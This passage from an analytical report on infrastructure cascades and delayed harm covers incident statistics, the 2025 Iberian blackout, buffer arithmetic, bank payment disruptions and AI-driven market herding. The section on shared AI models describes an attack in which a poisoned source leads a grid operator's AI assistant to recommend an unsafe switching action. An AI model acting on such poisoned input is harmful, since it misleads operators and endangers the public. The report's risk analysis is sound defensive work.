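*Infrastructure interdependency analysis* (Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles, 2009) gives a rough frequency for Britain, based on about six years of media reports from the same Dutch organisation. It reports that 19 of 125 incidents, or 15 per cent, spread to another infrastructure. It also gives the total number of incidents as 203, without explaining the difference. A total of 203 would make the share 9 per cent. If each spreading incident had directly caused just one further failure, m would be between 0.09 and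 0.15, and the expected total between 1.1 and 1.2 failures.

Long chains should then be very rare. If each failure had a 0.15 probability of spreading to the next service, about one incident in 2,000 would spread through four further services. Stergiopoulos and colleagues similarly report, from media-based statistics, that infrastructure four or five steps away from the first failure is rarely affected. In the model that Bloomfield and colleagues fitted to the British incidents, the frequency of events falls almost exponentially as the number of affected infrastructures rises. But they had only 19 cascades, so the model's estimates for very large ones are extrapolations.

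News-based data can make cascades look too common, because reporters may ignore small failures that affect nobody else, or too rare, because they may miss secondary effects that never become public. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) adds that researchers collect failure data without a standard method and that past failures may be a poor guide to new disasters. The Dutch and British figures also predate much of today's dependence on cloud computing, which could have created new paths for failures to spread.

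The incident database of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, can break incidents down by sector, root cause, number of users and duration, but not by the order in which sectors failed. Because one incident can count in several sectors, a forecaster could count incidents that affected both energy and health care, but would need the underlying reports to tell a cascade from a common-mode failure.

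Individual cases show links that people overlooked. During the 2007 floods in England, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, electricity failures stopped some of the pumps protecting Hull, which caused further flooding. This is closer to the feedback in the network model, but it stayed local. Elsewhere, officials feared that the Ulley reservoir's dam would collapse and switched off many essential services in the area below it. A model of physical connections would miss this kind of disruption because it began before anything had failed at the dam.

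van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their findings weakened the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure. That is reasonable if the purpose of oversight is to find a large number of unknown links between services. It is less convincing if the purpose is to prevent rare disasters, since even a large collection of ordinary incidents contains few of those.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

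On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds. An expert panel from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructed the sequence. Power flows and voltages had oscillated twice in the half-hour before the blackout. At 12:32 the voltage in Spain began to rise, and just before 12:33 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off the generation connected through it. Within about 20 seconds, solar and wind plants in other provinces had disconnected too.

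Power plants have protective devices that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. But some of the plants that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. The loss of generation then made the grid's frequency fall, and automatic cuts to demand failed to stop it. At 12:33:21, protective devices cut the main alternating-current lines to France. Three seconds later, 27 seconds after the Granada failure, the Spanish and Portuguese systems had collapsed.

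Inside the grid, the failure cascaded, with m rising above 1 as each disconnection made others more likely. The cascade largely stopped at the French border. A small part of France lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe's grid kept running. Disconnection saved most of the wider system here, although the network model treats being cut off as failure.

The effects on other services resembled the pattern in the Dutch data. Trains and metros stopped, traffic lights went dark and many shops could not take card payments. Mobile networks deteriorated over the following hours as their back-up batteries ran down. The disruption was so widespread because many services depended directly on the grid, so they could fail without a long chain of one service bringing down another. The blackout was a cascade within the electricity system, but for users such as railways and supermarkets it was close to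 a common-mode failure, because the grid was a component they all shared.

Operators began with lines and plants that could supply electricity without the Iberian grid, and restored power outwards from there. A line from France was live again at 12:44 and the link from Morocco shortly after 13:00. Inside Spain and Portugal, operators used "black-start" plants, mainly hydroelectric, which can start without outside power. They used these plants to supply small areas, then joined the areas together. Portugal's transmission network was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, Central European time. Some services took longer, and Spain's long-distance trains did not resume until the next day.

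The Spanish government's investigation found no evidence of a cyberattack, and AI played no reported part, but the blackout is still useful for judging claims about AI. In *SoK*, a review of how advanced AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could make failures spread too fast for people to respond. They contrast this with physical failures that spread over hours. But the decisive part of the Iberian blackout took less than half a minute without AI, so operators had little chance to intervene by hand. AI might add more to the risk where people now have time to correct a mistake, such as when scheduling power plants for the next day.

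### What shared AI models and cloud providers change

Services with little else in common shared computer systems long before they shared AI models. In December 2005, an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England severely affected a nearby data centre. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the data centre held patient records and admissions systems for several hospitals, a payroll scheme worth about £1.4 billion and systems for several local authorities.

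Services that share software can also fail together, even when they are far apart. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries at the same time.

AI models could become shared components of this kind. Thapa and colleagues argue that if many operators use the same model, one compromised version could affect all of them. The shared weakness might also be in a cloud service, an update or the documents that several AI systems draw on. In their main example, an attacker alters a source that a grid operator's AI assistant uses. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it. Other software may then reuse the wrong information and spread the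 error further.

Sharing an AI model can make services fail together without raising the expected number of failures. Suppose 20 utilities each use a different AI controller, and each controller independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage in a year. The expected number of outages a year is 0.2, with an 18 per cent chance of at least one and practically no chance of 20. If all 20 utilities use the same controller, and its faults always affect everyone, the expected number is still 0.2, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 20 have an outage and a 99 per cent chance that none do.

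A large provider may also be better at finding and fixing faults. If the shared controller had only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the expected number of outages would fall to 0.02, a tenth of the number with separate controllers, but a joint failure would still be far more likely. A regulator who cares about average reliability might prefer the shared controller, while one who fears a national emergency might prefer several different ones. Most real systems will fall somewhere between fully shared and fully separate control, because utilities using the same model may give it different data, permissions and tasks.

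If a cloud outage takes an AI model offline, an operator whose staff use it only for advice can often carry on without it, but an operator that uses it to control equipment needs a manual procedure that works. A model that stays available but gives wrong instructions could be worse than one that goes offline, because operators may not realise that they should stop using it.

Thapa and colleagues set out ten questions about how failures involving AI spread between systems. The evidence behind these questions varies greatly, and most of it comes from failures that did not involve AI.

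| Question, in brief | What data exist |
|---|---|
| Which connections carry failures? | Incident records, mainly for energy and telecommunications |
| How do failures move between sectors? | The Dutch and British incident data |
| How fast do they spread? | Timed reconstructions of single events, such as the Iberian blackout |
| When does AI make the spread worse? | Proposed mechanisms; no measured rate |
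| How does the shape of the network matter? | Mathematical models and the one-way pattern in incident data |
| Where do feedback loops arise? | Models and single cases, such as Hull's pumps |
| When do protective systems make things worse? | The Iberian disconnections, without AI |
| How do failures spread through suppliers? | Single cases, such as Buncefield and CrowdStrike |
| How do they cross from office to industrial systems? | Single cases, including the Mexican utility, where the AI-assisted attempt failed |
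| What stops a cascade? | Incident data showing that most stop quickly; few comparisons of causes |

Thapa and colleagues describe the evidence on AI and the spread of failure between systems as sparse, partly because such cascades are difficult to observe. Of the 226 sources in their review, only 23 dealt with this spread, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. They caution that the number of sources measures how much has been published, not how often incidents happen.

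The most useful data that forecasters lack may be a list of which operators rely on which AI models and cloud services. Thapa and colleagues name better records of AI dependencies as one of six open research problems, and note that today's inventory tools are immature. Such records would show how many utilities the failure of a shared model could reach, and which of them had let the model control equipment, though not how likely the failure is. Without them, forecasters of a common-mode AI failure have to guess both its likelihood and how many services it would affect. For ordinary cascades, they can at least start from the British data, in which roughly 10 to 15 per cent of reported incidents spread.

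## Why the loss of a service shows late

In the Iberian blackout, batteries kept mobile networks going for a while after the power failed. Batteries, water tanks, spare pumps and manual procedures are all buffers, which keep a service going after its input has failed. The time to effect is the interval between the initial failure and when users first lose service. Operators have that long to prevent harm, and forecasters can't know whether an attack was harmless until that time has passed.

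### Stock divided by the gap

Let S be the stock, measured in days of normal use. Let d be current use and r the remaining supply, both as shares of normal use. Each day the users draw d and the damaged supply puts back r, so the stock shrinks by the difference:

time to effect = S / (d − r)

Suppose a town's waterworks holds 12 days' stock of a treatment chemical, and an attack on the manufacturer cuts deliveries by 60 per cent. If the town's use stays at its normal level (d = 1) and deliveries cover 40 per cent of that (r = 0.4), the stock falls by 0.6 of a day's normal use each day and runs out after 20 days. If the town cuts its use by 20 per cent, the stock falls by 0.4 a day and lasts 30 days. If it could cut use by 60 per cent, deliveries would match use and the stock would not run out.

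Now suppose the manufacturer resumes full deliveries on day 25. Without rationing, the town has been short for five days, but with rationing it still has two days' stock, and its residents may never learn that anything was wrong. Someone who counted only shortages would record a serious attack in the first case and nothing in the second, although the attackers did the same thing in both.

The town has to start rationing while everything still looks normal. If it starts on day 10, it has six days' stock left, which lasts another 15 days at the lower rate of loss, just long enough to reach the repair. If it starts on day 15, the stock runs out halfway through day 23. The last safe day to start is therefore day 10, ten days before a shortage would have appeared without rationing.

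Nobody knows in advance when a repair will be finished, so a forecast needs the probability that it will take longer than the stock lasts. If repairs take 15 days on average, and an unfinished repair has the same chance of being completed each day, about 26 per cent take more than 20 days and about 14 per cent take more than 30. Cutting use by a third would make a 20-day stock last 30 days, which would roughly halve the probability of a shortage.

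The formula becomes unreliable when supply and use are nearly equal. With use at 80 per cent of normal and supply at 70 per cent, 12 days' stock lasts 120 days, but if supply is actually 65 per cent, it lasts 80 days. In the original example, the same five-point error would have changed the estimated start of the shortage by less than two days.

Real services usually have several buffers. If a generator takes over when a battery is empty, the service can run for their combined time. But if a service needs two components at once, it stops as soon as either one does. If users can switch between two services, such as landlines and mobile phones, they lose contact only when both have failed.

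### How long back-up lasts in a power cut

*What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), a study for the German parliament, examines a power cut that covers several federal states and lasts at least two weeks. It estimates how long each service could keep running on its own stocks and back-up power.

| Service | What stops at once | What lasts longer |
|---|---|---|
| Landline telephones | Cordless phones, internet routers | Local exchanges: 15 minutes to 8 hours |
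| Mobile telephones | Masts without back-up | Other masts: mostly 15 minutes to 8 hours |
| Hospitals | Scanners, canteens, office computers | Essential equipment: 1 to 2 days' fuel |
| Water | Pumps without generators | Tanks: usually under a day; generators: about 5 days' fuel |
| Sewage | Many of the pumps that lift sewage | Treatment plants: about 5 days' fuel |
| Vehicle fuel | Most petrol stations | Large reserves that are hard to deliver |
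| Food | Much of the processing industry | Shop shelves: a few days |
| Cash | Cash machines | Bank branches that stay open: a few days |

These times mostly apply when nobody recharges the batteries or refills the tanks. They describe how much energy is stored, and users can lose service earlier or later.

Telephone service can fail well before the network's longest-lasting back-up power runs out. The trunk exchanges that connect different areas can run on back-up power for 8 to 48 hours, or by one estimate for three or four days. But calls must first pass through a local exchange, which in a wide blackout will have stopped long before. Operators put their best back-up in the trunk exchanges because it helps most there in a small power cut, when local exchanges elsewhere still work. Mobile networks may also become overloaded within minutes, while their batteries are still nearly full. After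 heavy snow cut the power in the Münsterland region of Germany in 2005, 88 per cent of 592 residents surveyed said they had been unable to use the landline network, and 73 per cent said the same of their mobile phones.

Ontario did better in the North American blackout of August 2003. Landlines largely kept working, and all mobile services were back to normal by the fourth day, partly because some companies had brought in generators from outside the province. The province had also prepared well after an ice storm in 1998. A forecast based only on battery capacity would have missed both advantages. They may be smaller in a blackout that covers most of a country, since generators have to come from somewhere that still has power to spare.

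Replacing old equipment can unintentionally shorten a buffer. The relay stations for the German emergency services' analogue radio had back-up power for 4 to 8 hours, but the base stations of the planned digital replacement had batteries for 2 hours. In mid-2009 about half of Germany's 39 million landline connections were still analogue, and a simple analogue telephone draws its power from the exchange. Since then, most connections have moved to internet telephony, which stops when the household's router loses power. The 2011 estimates of how long landlines keep working are therefore probably too long for a home today.

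Hospitals are better protected, but only for part of their work. Their generators supply 5 to 10 per cent of normal power, enough for emergency operating theatres, ventilators and the refrigeration of blood. Other parts of the health system fail sooner and send patients to hospitals. Between 60,000 and 80,000 people in Germany depended on dialysis, mostly in centres that probably had no emergency power and would have to stop within about eight hours. In the state of Baden-Württemberg, only around a third of old people's and nursing homes had back-up power. In the formula, a hospital's use rises while its stock falls. Hospital pharmacies must hold two weeks' supply of medicines at average demand, but this would last a little over nine days if demand rose by half. Petermann and colleagues expected a disaster by the end of the first week at the latest, with very many people dead or harmed, unless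 supplies and staff arrived from outside.

How soon people lose water depends on which floor they live on. Upper storeys can lose their supply as soon as the booster pumps stop, while people lower down can keep using the water left in the tanks. German technical rules call for storing at least 24 hours' supply, but the tanks are rarely full when a failure occurs, and the average supplier can maintain supply for less than a day. The US National Academies warn that a power cut of more than a few hours can run down tanks and reservoirs, because large pumps sometimes have no generators of their own.

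Waterworks with generators can run at 30 to 60 per cent of normal output. At 60 per cent, a full day's storage would last two and a half days, or as long as the generator fuel if customers cut their use by 40 per cent. Customers have room to make such a cut, because eating and drinking account for only 6 per cent of the water that German households and small businesses use, and flushing toilets for 27 per cent. If people used water for nothing else, a full day's storage would last about three days with no new supply. However, using less water makes sewage thicker, which leaves deposits that block the sewers.

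Sewage can begin to escape within hours, because many of the pumps that lift it have no back-up power. In the Münsterland, crews solved this by pumping out the tanks at lifting stations and driving the sewage to the next sewer in slurry tankers. The tankers provided a buffer that an inventory of generators would not have included.

Vehicle fuel has the opposite problem, a large buffer that people may be unable to use. Germany's legally required reserves could cover the emergency services even through a long blackout, and workers can fill tankers from the storage tanks by gravity. But the tankers need clear roads, and someone has to direct the drivers without telephones. Hospitals, waterworks and some telephone exchanges would all need refuelling within the same few days. Their back-up generators all depend on the same fuel delivery network, so they are not independent of one another. The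 S in the formula should therefore be the stock that can be delivered, which may be far smaller than the stock that exists.

Food stocks also delay the effects of a power cut, but not for long. German retail warehouses held large stocks, but most of the food was chilled or frozen, and only a few warehouses had emergency power for more than two days. Without refrigeration, much of that food would spoil before anyone could eat it. Cash has the shortest buffer for people who keep little at home, because cash machines stop working immediately.

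The evidence for much of this is thin. Petermann and colleagues found no current, systematic survey of the possible effects on telecommunications, and the estimates they collected for mobile masts contradicted one another. They interviewed water companies but warned against generalising from a few operators to more than 6,200, and they found that nobody had modelled what a long blackout would do to water systems. The recent European and North American blackouts they could draw on had lasted no more than about a week. They nevertheless conclude in their summary that preventing "a collapse of society as a whole" would be almost impossible, a much firmer claim than their data can support.

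In 2018 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, studied an outage "beyond modern experience" in *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*. According to Skinner, it too reported a poor understanding of how long different services could run without electricity. It added that restoring power to a hospital first may not be enough, because the hospital also needs water and sewerage. So a forecaster should give a range of times for each service in a long blackout and expect some ranges to be wide.

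### The ball-bearing raids of 1943

The best-known historical test of these ideas was the Allied bombing of Schweinfurt, the town that made around half of Germany's ball bearings, which reduce friction in engines and other machines. According to the spring 1943 plan for the Allied bomber offensive, the loss of the bearing plants would disrupt the production of tanks, aircraft and guns almost at once.

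On 17 August 1943 American bombers severely damaged the bearing plants at Schweinfurt. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which examined German records after the war, found that the plants' September output was 35 per cent of its level before the raid. If the other plants kept up their production, Germany had lost about a third of its bearing output. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but by the Survey's count the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers. They could not sustain such losses and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

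Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, wrote in his memoir *Inside the Third Reich* that the reserves lasted six to eight weeks after the first raid. With a third of supply missing, that implies a stock equal to two to three weeks of normal use. The second raid came eight weeks after the first, so by his account it struck as the reserves were running out. On the simplest reading of the formula, German factories should then have run short.

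The Survey found no evidence that the raids measurably affected essential war production. German engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, which lowered d. A commissioner with sweeping powers moved production to other places, and workers repaired the plants quickly because the bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machine tools, both of which raised r. The Survey also describes the stocks as substantial, which is hard to reconcile with Speer's account. Whatever their size, the stocks gave people time to lower d and raise r. By the autumn of 1944, despite further raids, output was back to its earlier level.

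The planners were right that Germany couldn't fight without bearings, but they misjudged how quickly a cut in output would become a shortage and how much the Germans could do in the meantime. The target may still have been a good one. Speer believed that simultaneous and repeated attacks on all the bearing plants would have seriously weakened arms production after two months and stopped it after four. Those raids never took place, so his estimate is speculative, but even his worst case included months of delay.

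The raids are a better guide to some kinds of infrastructure than to others. Treatment chemicals, spare parts and fuel resemble bearings because people can store them and use less of them. But a hospital with two days of generator fuel has no time to redesign anything, and a national grid stores very little electricity relative to what its customers use.

### Delays before anything fails

In the examples so far, the delay begins when a supply is cut, but an attacker may already have been inside the system for years. Hammer recounts that in February 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was positioning itself to disrupt services in a crisis. The intrusion had not affected services during that time, so a count of outages would not have revealed it.

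When intruders wait before disrupting anything, the number of utilities they enter in a year is a poor measure of how many they could disrupt at once. Suppose attackers break into ten utilities a year and lose access to a fifth of those they hold each year, because someone finds them or replaces the equipment. The number they hold levels off at 50, where they gain ten and lose ten each year. If defenders doubled the rate at which intruders lose access, that number would fall to 25, even if attackers broke in as often as before.

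The delay between a break-in and an outage also distorts estimates of how dangerous break-ins are. If the break-ins that eventually cause an outage do so at a random time within five years, only a fifth of those outages will have happened after one year. A forecaster who judged the break-ins at that point would have to multiply the apparent risk by five. That correction may fail too, since a state that is waiting for a crisis won't choose the time at random. Its footholds may cause no outages for five years and then several in one week.

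Attackers can also lose access over time, which makes long waits less dangerous than they look. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that cyber weapons are sensitive to changes in the systems they target. It also quotes a US defence advisory panel, which concluded in 2017 that nobody could stockpile such weapons and be confident that they would work when needed. If an attacker lost a fifth of its remaining footholds each year, it would still have about a third of today's footholds after five years.

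Faults can also lie dormant without anyone waiting to exploit them. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room stopped working without any alert, so the operators missed the first signs of trouble on their power lines. Engineers later traced the failure to a programming error that showed up only when two processes accessed the same data at almost the same moment. The manufacturer, General Electric, said the software had run for more than three million hours without the error appearing.

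A fault that appears once in three million hours would take an average of about 340 years to show up in a single control room. Across 100 control rooms, it would appear roughly every three and a half years. No utility could learn much about such a fault from its own experience, so utilities would have to pool their records. Utilities that shared an AI controller would have to do the same, though they couldn't use pooled records to foresee a fault that a particular date triggered everywhere at once.

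### Two ways to misread the quiet period

Before a buffer runs out, the absence of harm is weak evidence that an attack was harmless. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 that the attack on the chemical manufacturer will cause a shortage, and thinks that any shortage would have a 10 per cent chance of showing by day 10 and a 90 per cent chance of showing by day 25. If no shortage has shown by day 10, the probability should fall only to about 0.28. If there is still none by day 25, it should fall to about 0.04.

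Emerson Brooking, an expert on international security, told Skinner that the aftermath of a very large cyberattack could "look boring, at least at first", because attackers would probably start with a weak system and use it to reach more important ones. Buffers would also delay the visible effects. Officials might truthfully announce on the first evening that the public had noticed nothing, but that would be no grounds for reassurance. Official figures for costs and deaths arrive even later.

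A forecast's deadline should also allow for this delay. Suppose a question asks whether an attack will interrupt a town's water by 31 December 2028. If the town's chemical supplier is attacked in mid-December, the taps could keep running until January, and the forecaster would score the event as not having happened. A better question would require the attack to occur by the end of December and allow two more months for the interruption.

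A service with a buffer can keep running after its input fails, so forecasters make the opposite error if they assume that it collapses at once. Most recorded cyberattacks on utilities ended before the larger buffers ran out. The Ukrainian blackouts lasted up to six hours, which a hospital with a day's fuel can get through. In Braham, Minnesota, treatment was down for nearly two hours, less than a tenth of the time covered by the storage that German rules require. Multiplying the number of people affected by the harm per person of a week-long blackout would have overestimated the damage from these attacks many times over.

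Harm also grows unevenly with time. By the German estimates, many telephones fail within the first eight hours, water fails in many places within a day, hospital generators stop after one or two days, and generators at waterworks stop after about five. A 30-hour outage can therefore do much more than 1.5 times the damage of a 20-hour one. Forecasters need to estimate the chances that an outage will last longer than eight hours, one day, two days and five days, not just its average duration. They can then match each duration to the services that would fail, and consider which of those services are likely to get more fuel in time.

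### When the shortage outlasts its cause

After an attack ends, stocks recover only if suppliers deliver more than people use, and the time this takes is the missing stock divided by the daily surplus. Suppose the town that did not ration its treatment chemical has used up all 12 days' worth, and the manufacturer can now deliver 10 per cent more than the town needs. Refilling takes 120 days. If a second attack cuts deliveries by 60 per cent after 30 of those days, the town has only three days' stock and runs short after five days, compared with 20 the first time. Two equal attacks can therefore cause shortages after very different delays, and a forecaster who based the second delay on the first would expect the shortage far too late.

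Restarting a service also takes work unrelated to the original fault. After a long blackout, technicians would have to recharge thousands of batteries in the telephone network and refill its fuel tanks. When pressure in the water mains falls, air can get into the pipes, and the surge when the supply restarts can damage them. Water companies may have to clean their pipes before normal service resumes.

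Repairs can back up, leaving some customers waiting long after an attack ends. Suppose attackers disable 30 controllers a day for ten days while crews restore 20 a day. When the attack stops, 100 controllers are still out of action, and the crews need five more days to restore them. If AI tools let the attackers disable 60 a day, the backlog grows to 400 and takes 20 days to clear. Doubling the pace of the attack quadruples the backlog because the crews were already working at full capacity. If the attackers disabled only 15 a day, the crews would keep up and no lasting backlog would form.

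Bahrami and colleagues base a wider argument on this comparison of attack and recovery speeds. They think cyberattacks have mattered less in war than theorists predicted partly because their effects were often temporary and reversible. AI could change that by letting attackers strike faster than victims can find the money and staff to recover, so that reversible damage becomes permanent in practice. The mechanism is sound, as the queue shows, but their method is conceptual and draws on past cases, most of which are evidence against lasting damage. For example, they judge that Russia's attacks on Ukraine's communications and energy systems at the start of the 2022 invasion had limited effects and that recovery was quick.

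The argument also depends on AI speeding up attacks more than repairs. If the crews in the example could restore 40 controllers a day, even the faster attack would leave a backlog of 200, which they would clear in five days, the same as before either side used AI. Repairs that fast are plausible where crews are reloading software, which they can copy from one machine to the next. They are much less plausible where attackers have wrecked heavy equipment, since a large power transformer can take more than a year to replace.

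## Effects on payments, banks and financial markets

Banks also have a buffer in their reserves, which are deposits at the central bank that they use to pay one another. A bank that stops receiving payments can keep making them until its reserves run low. An attack can drain these reserves without anyone stealing money. It can also make depositors withdraw their money, or set off a wave of automated selling. Prices can fall within minutes of bad news and banks can run short of cash within a day, but a lack of loans takes months to hurt the businesses that depend on them.

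### When a bank can receive payments but not send them

Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, completes a payment as soon as it gets the sender's instruction, without any action by the receiving bank. So if an attack disables a bank's computers, the bank keeps receiving money but can't send any, and the banks it should have paid run short of money.

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) estimated how far the shortage would spread. They took the payments banks made on each business day of 2018, deleted the payments sent that day by one of the five most active banks, and recalculated every other bank's reserves at the end of the day. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves were more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days.

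On average, the attack impaired only 6 per cent of institutions, but these held 38 per cent of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The assets are concentrated because the five banks send nearly half of all payments by value, much of it to other large banks. In the journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee's *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), the attack impaired an average of 31 per cent of the network.

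A bank that is impaired in this sense may still be able to make payments. If its reserves average $10 billion with a standard deviation of $1 billion, it counts as impaired at $7.9 billion. The 38 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of the banking system that would stop working after one day.

The disruption gets worse if banks react by holding back payments. In a second version of the simulation, each bank stopped paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceeded its receipts by more than the largest gap it had recorded in 2018. This hoarding hardly changed the number of impaired banks, but the total value of missed payments could exceed 2.5 times a day's US economic output. The comparison with output exaggerates the severity, because Fedwire carries about 34 times a day's output on an ordinary day. Most of the missed payments were also transfers between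 financial institutions, and delaying a payment by a day does not mean that the same amount of output is lost.

Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if the attacked bank sent no payments for five days while all others paid as usual, the average shortfall would grow from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth, by which time 37 per cent of institutions would have run out of reserves. The shortfall grows more than fivefold over the five days because it is measured from the impairment threshold, and many banks start with reserves well above that.

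Attackers could do more damage by choosing the day. Payments peak on predictable dates, and an attack on one of those dates had about 11 per cent more impact than one on an average day. On the worst possible day for each bank, the impact was 63 per cent greater, but attackers would need to know the whole network's payments in advance to identify that day.

They could also attack a supplier that several banks share. When Eisenbach and colleagues simulated disabling every client of one data-management company, banks with 60 per cent of assets became impaired. Smaller failures of this kind already happen. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) describes how a power fault at a Google data centre in London disrupted the Revolut and Lloyds banking apps in October, and a hardware bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments at several US banks in November.

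Some payment systems use netting to reduce the amount banks have to send each other. If one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $90 million, only $10 million has to move. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated that if the US netting system CHIPS failed and banks sent the full amounts through Fedwire instead, the extra payments would average about three times the banks' daily reserves.

Two past disruptions are evidence that one bank's technical fault can leave others short of cash, and that a central bank can contain the damage if its own systems work. In 1985 a software failure left the Bank of New York unable to deliver securities as agreed, and the Federal Reserve lent it $23 billion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some banks could not send payments and built up more money than they wanted, while others held on to theirs because they didn't know what payments would arrive.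 The Federal Reserve responded by supplying ample extra reserves.

### When depositors doubt a bank's records

In a bank run, depositors hurry to withdraw because they fear that those who wait will get nothing. *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) describes how a cyberattack can start a run at a solvent bank. An attacker steals deposits, corrupts the account records or locks customers out. Companies and investment funds, which need their money every day to pay wages and suppliers, move it elsewhere before the same thing happens to them. Customers of a second bank can't tell whether it is also under attack, so they withdraw as well, and their withdrawals give the remaining customers another reason to leave.

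Depositors may be unable to run on an attacked bank because, as Eisenbach and colleagues point out, a bank that cannot send payments cannot pay out withdrawals either. The run may instead hit the bank's unaffected businesses or other banks, and a forecaster who watched only the attacked bank's deposits would miss it.

Duffie and Younger tested whether large banks had enough cash. In the third quarter of 2018, the 12 US banking groups they studied held more than $2.8 trillion in wholesale deposits, which come from companies and institutions rather than households. Reserves covered about 25 per cent of these deposits. Reserves together with government bonds and other assets that banks can sell quickly covered 78 per cent. Duffie and Younger then modelled a typical large bank in three 30-day runs.

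| Run | Wholesale deposits withdrawn in 30 days | Result for the typical large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, based on bank regulations | About 24% | Enough cash |
| Adverse cyber run | 50% | Enough cash |
| Severe cyber run | 75% | Moderate shortfall, which borrowing against bonds could cover |

Custody banks, which hold securities on behalf of investors, were weaker than the average. Their cover was only about 50 per cent, so the adverse run alone would have used up nearly all the assets they could sell.

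The speed of withdrawals matters as much as the total. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, withdrawals from one class of money-market fund peaked at more than 10 per cent a day. If a bank lost 10 per cent of its remaining wholesale deposits each day, reserves covering a quarter of those deposits would run out on the third day, and half the deposits would be gone within a week. In March 2023 depositors at Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about $42 billion in one day, roughly a quarter of total deposits and about the share that the study's conventional scenario spreads over a month. The bank was much smaller than the 12 banks in the study, its depositors were unusually alike, and they feared losses rather than a cyberattack. But the episode suggests that withdrawals could be faster than the study's 30-day scenarios assume.

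The calculation covers only a bank's ability to meet withdrawals. It assumes that the bank can sell bonds without lowering their price and that lenders will still accept bonds as security, although lenders might avoid any bank whose computers could freeze their money. Payments can also stop even if a bank survives a run. Five institutions originated more than 60 per cent of the activity on the network that carries many American wages and bill payments. Depositors could move their money to money-market funds that hold government debt, but those funds can't process payrolls. Duffie and Younger therefore suggested an emergency payment system that would start when the usual banks couldn't operate.

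A rumour may be enough to start a bank run. In 2014 phishing emails falsely claimed that a Bulgarian bank, FIB, was short of cash, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Another Bulgarian bank was already in trouble, which made the claim easier to believe. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lectures at the London School of Economics, Danielsson (2026) argues that a convincing AI-made fake could now have this effect worldwide in seconds. If so, the number of times banks are hacked is a poor predictor of the number of runs.

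### When trading programs sell together

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly programs can move prices. According to the US regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, at 2:32 p.m. a fund manager's program began selling about $4.1 billion worth of S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows that share index. The program tied its pace of selling to trading volume and ignored the price. Fast-trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

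In the four and a half minutes up to 2:45:27, the futures fell by more than 5 per cent. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the futures began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling, and a few sold for a cent. By about 3 o'clock most prices were near their earlier level. The episode took less than half an hour and did no lasting damage to the companies whose shares had collapsed.

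Trading programs can react to false news of an attack in the same way. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within a few minutes, and regained it almost as fast once the agency denied the story.

A simple instruction started the 2010 flash crash. A newer worry is that many firms will rely on similar AI models. Danielsson describes how this could cause a sell-off. Because a few companies supply the best models and a few others supply the financial data, firms see the same risk at the same moment. They sell together, leaving too few buyers, and the price falls further than the news justifies. Other models treat the fall as new information and sell as well. Something similar happened without modern AI in August 2007, when funds running the same strategies unwound them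 at once.

Selling before others do can be sensible for an individual firm. When the investment fund Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted early and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura, which were slowest to act, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model such decisions mathematically and find that AI makes crises faster and more severe. The likelihood of a crisis depends directly on how effectively the authorities respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm that leaves its money in the market gains 1 if there is no crisis and loses 9 if there is one, while a firm that pulls out gains and loses nothing. The firm should pull out once it thinks the probability of a crisis is above 10 per cent. If the central bank would act soon enough in half of all crises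 for the firm to break even, the firm should stay until the probability passes about 18 per cent. An AI system that expects help to come too late will therefore pull out on weaker evidence, and if others do the same, their withdrawals may themselves cause the crisis.

Central banks take the risk seriously but have little data on it. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. Hansen and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, reported evidence to the contrary in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They gave language models a laboratory task used to study herding, in which each trader has some private information and can see what others have done. The models relied more on their own information than people do, and so followed others less. But when the researchers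 told them to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd where herding was profitable.

That experiment tests whether traders copy one another, but models that never copy may still sell together because they started from the same data. Neither the experiment nor the theory shows how often AI trading turns bad news into a crash. The flash crash is better evidence of how fast prices can fall than of how often such falls will happen or how long they will last.

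### From minutes to months

| What changes | Usual time | What a forecaster can watch |
|---|---|---|
| Share and bond prices | Seconds to minutes | Size of the fall, and how much is left after a day |
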